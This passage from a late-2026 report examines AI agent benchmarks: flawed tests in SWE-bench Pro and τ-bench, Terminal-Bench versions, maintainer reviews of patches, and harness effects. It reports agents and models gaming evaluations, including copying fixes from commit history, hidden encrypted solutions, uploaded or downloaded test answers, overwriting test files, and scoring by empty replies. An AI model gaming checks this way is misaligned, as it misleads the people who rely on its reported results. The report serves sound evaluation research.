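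The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another, the tests expected the wrong result from an "is not one of" comparison, so a correct solution would fail.

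Top scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, while experienced engineers found them in 249. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that an incomplete fix could pass. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

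OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had removed the benchmark from its coding index in June. Some models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, its record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

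OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE, the overall score for GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. DeepSWE may simply suit GPT-5.5 better, but a buyer who relied on the index in May would have seen Claude Opus 4.8 ranked higher.

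SWE-rebench addresses contamination by regularly replacing its tasks with new ones. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the February 2026 round used issues filed in 46 repositories between 2 January and 1 March. A model that finished training before January could not have seen the fixes. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the Chinese model GLM-5 with 62.8%.

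AI Productivity puts the spread among the top six models in the February round at nearly six points, compared with 1.3 on Verified, and suggests that some models owed their Verified scores to contamination. That is possible, but the round had only 57 tasks, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly ten points. AI-Radar's figures for the top six are also only 4.4 points apart, and the new issues may have been harder. Fresh tasks rule out memorised answers for a while, but a small set can't rank models that are nearly equal.

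### Terminal-Bench versions and the scores of late 2026

Terminal-Bench has changed quickly since its launch, so its scores mean little without a version number. The dates and task counts come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by a company that supports the benchmark:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
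| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, more time allowed |

Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours for every task, corrected faulty tasks and removed two tasks that the latest models always solved.

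*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them in version 2.1 raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The defects had generally lowered agents' scores without favouring particular agents much. SWE-bench Pro's faults affected models less evenly, at least for GPT-5.5.

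By 1 October 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted version 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%. Version 4.0 separates models more clearly. These are some of the results on Snorkel AI's page, with the cost of running all the tasks:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
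| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% ± 3.4 | $1,800 |

Newer models had passed these by late November. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so about two tasks separate first place from third. The margins of error in the table cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. A different set of 66 equally hard tasks could easily change a score by ten points.

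Results can also differ greatly between coding tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, close to Astra's 74.1%, but 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9%. Part of the Terminal-Bench gap could come from the harness, but a difference this large suggests that changing code in a repository and completing long jobs in a terminal are separate skills.

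### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Wang and colleagues found more cases like the SymPy patch when they examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers also ran all the other tests in each repository. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed these additional tests.

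They then used an AI model to write tests that would expose differences in behaviour between each agent's patch and the human one, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Altogether, they estimated that weak tests had raised the agents' scores by 6.2 percentage points.

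Better tests would catch more of these errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that first writes tests for code the existing tests never run. The method then creates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them.

Even perfect tests would not check whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. To assess this, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The patches covered 95 tasks, and nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

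The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had previously accepted them all. METR treated this as the highest score anyone could expect and divided the models' results by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

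A few features of the study could have affected the gap. The reviewers may have recognised some human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse. But METR also told reviewers not to reject a patch because it lacked new tests, which helped the models. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

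The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue. OpenAI found a much higher share of faulty tasks in its audit, 59.4%, but it had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing. An agent can also fail a faulty task because its patch really is wrong.

Some newer benchmarks are meant to measure what maintainers care about. FrontierCode, from the company behind Devin, tests whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change. In the version used in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, an attempt gets nothing if it fails any essential check. Passing all of them earns at least 70%, and the less important checks decide the remaining 30%. Artificial Analysis also gives zero to a passing attempt that broke the rules.

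### Scores that developers report themselves

Many published scores come from the companies that make the models, and these companies also choose the settings, which can affect the results. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists two scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 84.3% reported by OpenAI and 88.0% reported by Anthropic. OpenAI reported 88.0% for its own GPT-5.5, which puts it almost four points ahead of Mythos 5 using OpenAI's figure for that model, but level with it using Anthropic's.

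According to OpenAI's notes to the GPT-6 Astra announcement, each score is the highest at any effort setting, which favours lucky results, as private testing does on Arena. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". A customer could give the same instruction, but OpenAI mentions it in the notes only for Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra, slightly below the 58.2% on Snorkel AI's page, so there is no sign that OpenAI exaggerated that result.

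Independent testers also disagree with each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI reported a score of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis reported 91.4%. Differences in harness and settings are a likely cause, so a gap between a developer's score and an independent tester's is not in itself evidence of dishonesty.

Some companies that build agents broke the rules. In its *Leaderboard integrity update*, the Terminal-Bench team reported that the makers of an agent called OB-1 had hidden encrypted solutions inside their program. OB-1's makers later apologised. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, had uploaded the test files along with its own software, which QuantFlow called an accident. Another agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet. The team removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard and scored the affected ForgeCode attempts as zero. It now requires a full log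 of every passing attempt and uses an AI judge to check the logs for shortcuts.

### Agents on Rails

A team that uses one programming framework can learn a lot from a much smaller test. In August 2026 the Rails Foundation, which promotes the web framework Ruby on Rails, published the first results of a benchmark it had commissioned from the software company Evil Martians. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) describes the first stage as small, self-contained tasks that each isolate one ability. The 21 tasks are all based on a web application called Writebook. Each model tries every task three times in the same harness, and hidden checks determine whether it passes.

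Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported in *Agents on Rails* on 2 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. Claude Opus 5 had the same score, but its runs cost $120 in total, compared with $75 for Fable 5.1. Three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on one task, which it failed in all three runs. It solved each of the other 20 tasks at least once. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had succeeded in 57 runs, and GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 at a total cost of $3.31.

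A score of 92% over 63 runs has a margin of error of about 83% to 97%, and the true range is wider because the runs cover only 21 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth place with 84%, could therefore be just as good. Kryukov and Petrov say that Fable 5.1 had solved around 95% in preliminary runs and was unlucky in the official one, but few benchmarks would allow an official score to be replaced for that reason.

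Kryukov and Petrov also checked how the models solved the tasks. The ideal solution to each task uses a particular built-in Rails function. Fable 5.1 recalled the right function without prompting in 26 of 63 runs (41%), compared with 8% to 35% for earlier models. In eight runs it wrote its own replacement instead. Such code can pass every check but gives the team more to maintain, much like the patches that METR's reviewers rejected for their quality.

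Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed the same task, and scores of 92% leave little room to separate the best models. The tasks are also public, so later models may train on them. In September the organisers were preparing a second stage with longer tasks, including adding features and building an application from scratch.

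## τ-bench and function-calling tests: tool use scored by results

Coding agents can run almost any command, but an agent on an airline's help desk has a short list of tools, perhaps one that searches for flights and one that issues refunds, and the airline has rules about when to use them. Tests of this kind of work check the airline's records after the agent finishes, so an agent that refunds the wrong card fails even if its answer was polite.

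The work takes several skills, and a model can have some of them without the rest. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page of test results from a service that passes requests to many AI models, includes accounts of runs that went wrong. Most of the failures in this table come from them:

| Skill | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | To save a customer money, the agent tries to remove a passenger, which the airline forbids, instead of moving both passengers to cheaper seats |
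| Filling in arguments | The agent makes up a booking number and a passenger called John Doe |
| Ordering calls | The agent issues a voucher for a delay before it has changed or cancelled the booking |
| Obeying a policy | The agent cancels a cheap ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to cancel |
| Recovering from errors | The system rejects a payment because the amounts don't add up, and the agent sends the same payment dozens of times |
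| Knowing when not to act | The customer has several credit cards on file, and the agent charges one without asking which |

### Checking a single call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by testing single function calls. The model gets a request and a list of functions (tools), and has to write the right call. If someone asks for a three-day forecast for Oslo, the correct answer might be `get_forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`. The grader turns the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each argument and its value. It can then accept `get_forecast(days=3, city="Oslo")`, which means the same thing, and reject `days="three"`, because the function expects a number. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this check allows formatting differences that a plain text comparison would mark wrong, but is strict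 about types.

BFCL can also execute calls, and *TinyLLM* (2025) notes that BFCL reports results from both execution and the syntax check. According to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the syntax check can cover thousands of functions because it doesn't run them. Execution needs a working function for every task, but it can identify a correct result from a call that isn't in the answer key.

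Some BFCL tasks need several calls, and in others no function fits, so the model should make no call. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats deciding whether to call a tool as a separate skill. It cites When2Call, a test in which the model must choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and using no tool.

Version 3 of BFCL added multi-turn conversations. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to the required format, as EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes. The leading models in the BFCL paper excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

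A high score on single calls also leaves a lot untested. The agent that invented John Doe, Llama 3.1 8B, made a well-formed call, but the facts in it were wrong. BFCL's longer conversations follow material written in advance, so they don't test how a model copes with a customer who leaves things out or changes their mind.

### One airline task from start to finish

τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, lets the customer talk back. Sierra builds customer-service agents, and the benchmark imitates their work for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. It has written instructions about who it is and what it wants, which the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. For the airline, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *$\tau^2$-Bench*, list 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations,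 with six tools for reading the database and six for changing it.

In one task, the customer wants to add three checked bags to reservation FQ8APE, change the passenger, and upgrade from basic economy to economy, paying with a gift card. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 looked up the customer, found the right reservation among several, and confirmed the changes and the payment method. It then made three calls that changed the database, and the customer ended the conversation.

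The grader takes a fresh copy of the database, applies the calls in the answer key, and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. It does this with hashes, short codes computed from the whole database, so one wrong entry anywhere produces a mismatch. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact, and the grader searches the agent's messages for that text. The score is

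$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{message}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. GPT-5.1 scored 1. It could have looked things up in a different order and still passed, because only the final state counts.

The multiplication makes the scoring harsh. In another task, GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five business-class reservations but scored 0 because it told the customer that this had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. An agent that gave the saving as $23,552.50 would also fail, because the answer key contains only the rounded number.

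Since the grade depends on the database, the calls that change it matter most. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs with successful reference runs. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changed the database cut its odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this difference follows from the scoring rule, because an unwanted change to the database fails the task by definition. But an airline would probably set the same priorities, since an unnecessary cancellation can leave a passenger without a seat, while an unnecessary search only takes a moment.

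### Succeeding every time

OpenRouter did several runs of a task in which a customer asks to cancel a reservation but the policy forbids it. GPT-4o mini cancelled the reservation and promised a $208 refund in one run, but correctly refused in another. An average pass rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ separate attempts at the same task.

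If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then pass^k is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding twice in a row, a 41% chance of four in a row, and a 17% chance of eight. (The similarly named pass@k is much more generous, since it needs only one success in $k$ attempts.)

To estimate pass^k, testers run each of $T$ tasks $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the successes $c_i$ on each task:

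$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is about 54%. Its pass^8 is zero because two runs failed.

The 17% figure holds only if the agent has the same 80% chance on every task. An agent that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest would have both a pass rate and a pass^8 of 80%. Most agents fall between these extremes, so pass^8 has to be measured with repeated runs and can't be calculated from the average pass rate.

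An agent can be more consistent than another but less accurate. The leaderboard on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page rates agents on a set of airline tasks for both accuracy and consistent outcomes. One agent with 78.5% accuracy had a consistency score of 0.50, while another with 32.1% accuracy had 0.69, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks, which earns no credit under pass^k.

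### The agent that did nothing

When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing would also produce it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks by returning only empty replies. On the airline tasks, such an agent would outscore one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks checked only whether certain text from the database appeared in the agent's messages, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database.

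The researchers turned such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill that the task is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: a passing grade should mean that the agent really completed the task.
- Reporting: developers should publish their data and code, explain known flaws and their likely effect, give the statistical uncertainty, and compare results with suitable baselines.

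The do-nothing agent shows a failure of task validity, since passing required no knowledge of airline tickets. SWE-bench's incomplete tests are a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

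An agent that passes 40 of the 50 airline tasks can have passed at most 19 of them by doing nothing, so it must have completed at least 21 of the other 31, or 68%. Inaction therefore doesn't inflate every airline score by 38 points. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would show whether an agent is good at changing bookings or just tends to leave them alone. OpenRouter was still using the old rule in November 2026, and it warns on its page that an agent could pass the refusal tasks by transferring every customer to a human.

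### Repairs to the tasks and the scoring

τ-bench also had wrong answer keys. In one retail task, the policy said that customers could exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, but the answer key exchanged it for the identical item. An airline task expected a $150 voucher that the policy didn't allow. Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, corrected such errors and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton's leaderboard went further and dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks for faults that included wrong answer keys and flights on dates that had already passed. In December 2025 it also removed the results of one type of agent because the examples in its instructions contained tasks from the test, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

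Sierra's March 2026 announcement of a new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits many of its corrections to Amazon's audit and others to Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes in the latest release, for two domains with about 165 tasks in total.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the benchmark into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instructions about which to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing.

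They also discovered that the software treated an empty reply as a technical fault. It tried again up to three times, and if the replies stayed empty, it left that run out of the average. A model could thus raise its score by saying nothing when it was stuck. Counting those runs as failures had very different effects on two models:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, old scoring | 93.3% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
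| Qwen3.5-4B, corrected | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, old scoring | 85.3% | 84.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |

Under the old scoring, a model small enough to run on a laptop beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all three domains. The correction can only turn missing results into failures, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two small gains must come from differences between runs.

### Phone support, banking and voice

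The telecom tasks in that table come from τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025. In these tasks, the customer has tools too. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to explain what to do. A program builds the tasks by combining faults from 15 groups. It can produce 2,285 tasks, and the standard test uses 114 of them.

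At launch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 34%. Success rates were around 20% higher when agents controlled the phone themselves, so some of the failures came from guiding the customer through the fix rather than diagnosing the fault.

The simulated phone also makes the simulated customer more reliable, since the customer can read the phone's status instead of inventing it. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in retail. An agent can therefore lose several points in retail because of the customer's errors.

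Telecom no longer separates the best models. In Yano and colleagues' Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 reached 99.4% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached 98.2%.

In the banking tasks of τ³-bench, the agent first has to find the rules in a set of 698 documents. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, for instance, it might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks in March 2026. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the best result was 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

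The same release added spoken conversations, with background noise, interruptions and poor connections. The voice agents Sierra tested completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for the best text models. Many failures began when an agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't identify the caller. Sierra later reported that a voice model from xAI had reached 67% by April 2026.

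The more recent *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) combines tool use with coding by asking an AI to build a customer-service agent. The AI gets a company's records, existing code, and a client who knows what the agent should do. The benchmark then tests the finished agent in conversations with simulated customers. Agents built by the best setup, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these conversations. Agents written by experts passed 82.2%, so most of the tasks were achievable.

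### Real services and frozen copies

τ-bench's companies are imaginary, so testers can reset their databases after every run. Real services are harder to use in a benchmark. StableToolBench simulates online services because the results from real ones kept varying, as *TinyLLM* notes. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, relied on live websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. The checklist therefore advises developers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark.

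Frozen copies make scores comparable but remove some of the difficulty. A real booking system can go offline, change its interface or reject further requests, and an agent that has used only the frozen copy may fail when this happens.

OpenRouter's test simulates an airline but reaches the models through the same commercial providers that serve its customers. The same model can score differently from one provider to another, so a company that picks a model by its published score may find it more or less reliable through its own provider. OpenRouter uses the results to decide where to send requests that involve tools.

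### The order of models compared with the Text Arena

On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline test with 80.0%. It can't have ranked above 30th on Arena's uncorrected chat board in late October, since no OpenAI model did. GPT-5.1's lead on the airline test is very small, however, so the gap between the two rankings is weaker evidence that voters and the tool-use test disagree than it appears. The top ten entries are within two points of each other, and a single model's scores often vary by about that much between runs. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash scored 75.8% for less than one cent per task, compared with 39 cents for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter says it chose this test to compare providers, not the abilities of models.

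The model used to simulate the customer also affects the scores. OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, and Yano and colleagues used GLM-5.2. Results from the three can't be combined in one ranking, even for the same tasks.

Models sometimes rank in the same order on a single set of tests as they do on Arena. Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three domains of J-tau in October 2026, although the 1.5-point difference in retail was within the variation between runs. Fable 5 was also ahead of every OpenAI model on Arena's uncorrected board that month.

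The banking tasks are hard enough to distinguish strong models. In early December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the Text Arena on 22 November, was not in the top three. Muse Spark 1.2, an earlier version of Meta's model, was fifteenth in the Text Arena.

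These differences are also uncertain because there are few banking tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across all four domains, which leaves just under 100 for banking. A score near 50% on that many tasks has a margin of error of about ten points, so the first three models are effectively tied, and a model several places lower could be just as good.

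## The same model in different harnesses

In a Text Arena battle, little software stands between the visitor's prompt and the model's answer, so the vote mostly reflects what the model wrote. An agent's score depends much more on its harness, so one model can get different scores on the same tasks with different harnesses.

### The parts that change results

At every step, the harness sends the model standing instructions and tool descriptions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this text at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. More tools don't always help. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared 176 matched settings and found that ready-made tools improved results for models that were weak at the command line, while models that were good at it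 worked well with the command line alone and cost much less to run that way.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle the history of a job, which can grow longer than the model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history automatically. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so an attempt ends when the history no longer fits. This happened to Qwen3.8-27B in 11 of 45 attempts at hard SWE-bench tasks, though mostly on tasks it also failed in the other two harnesses.

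Retries and stopping rules can prevent a model from completing a good solution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several harnesses and read many of the logs. One harness, OpenHands, stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without the text to insert. In one of these runs, Kimi had finished its design but not yet written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

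Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model's reply hits the length limit. Pi, a small open-source harness, ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. OpenJiuwen kept 100 runs going this way, and 48 of them earned at least some credit.

Time limits apply both to single commands and to whole tasks. Pi sets no default limit on a command, and 34 of its runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. With a limit on the whole task, a slow harness can make a model look less able than it is. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a harness called Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 percentage points, but the gap closed when the model had more time.

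### When the better model depends on the harness

Suppose two models each attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with these invented pass rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 65% | 57% | 61% |

A leaderboard that used only harness X would put model A 10 points ahead, and one that used only Y would put model B 14 points ahead. If each developer submitted its best result, the leaderboard would list A at 70% and B at 64%. A company whose software already runs on harness Y might then pick A and get 50%, instead of the 64% it would have got with B.

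A statistician would split each score into parts:

$$\text{score}_{m,h} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{m,h} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the effect of the model, $b_h$ is the effect of the harness, and $c_{m,h}$ is the interaction, which is specific to each pairing of model and harness. Model A is one point below the overall average of 61%, and harness X is four points above it, so without an interaction, A in X would score 61 − 1 + 4 = 64%. It scores 70%, so the interaction is six points. The interaction here is larger than either the model effect or the harness effect, and a single column of scores can't show it.

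Each row of Artificial Analysis' coding leaderboard shows a model paired with a harness. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes each row as an "agent variant, not a model".

Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with real models. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
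| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands, and each score comes from one attempt per task, so that lead may be due to chance. But the gap between the models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to Pi, which is too much to be chance. Pi's lack of a time limit probably explains some of the change, since GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands.

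Changing the harness doesn't always change how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode. The three models finished in the same order in all three setups.

### Similar success at very different cost

*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger comparisons, is by researchers from UC Berkeley and Arena. It tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Each of the 21 combinations made three attempts, of at most 100 turns each, at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of fairly self-contained bug fixes, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. To compare costs fairly, the study applied the same price list, dated 1 September 2026, to every harness.

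Success rates hardly changed with the harness, but the cost of similar results varied by up to a factor of five. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, a company's own study from November 2026, reports a similar range of costs from a much larger experiment, which ran 22 harnesses with five models on 62 tasks, four times each. With the same model, the cost per task differed between the cheapest and the dearest harness by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.0, and the best-value harness was different for every model.

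Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger difference in tokens. They tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, with a limit of 15 minutes per task:

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
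| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Each model's pass rate varied by no more than eight points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. In failed runs, Goose tended to give up when it got stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

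The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. That is less than the instructions and tool description that mini-SWE-agent sends at every step, and Goose also loads a list of the project's files. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out text the harness sent more than once. Vats and Golev list differences in token counting as a limitation but consider the 40-fold gap robust.

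The number of tokens used is also a poor guide to cost. Most of the text in a long job is history that the model has already processed, and providers charge less for it. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its normal input price for this text, and the developer of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29%. A harness that resends a lot of history can therefore use many more tokens without a proportional increase in cost.

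### The case that the harness matters as much as the model

*How good is your harness?*, an analysis presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, came to a different conclusion. It used a statistical method to estimate how much of the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores was due to the model and how much to the harness. Choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

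Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further and argue that the harness often matters more. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

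Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. Measured as variance, the harness effect was 7.8 times as large as the model effect.

### Why the studies disagree

The size of the harness effect depends on which harnesses a study includes. Zhang and colleagues built their minimal harness without retries, checks or any way to shorten the history, then added these features to the other two. HarnessTax compared three finished products, whose developers had presumably already fixed the worst problems. Vats and Golev also gave their three harnesses nearly the same instructions, which removed one of the usual differences between harnesses.

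A poor adapter between a harness and a benchmark can lower the score so much that it can be mistaken for a large difference between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

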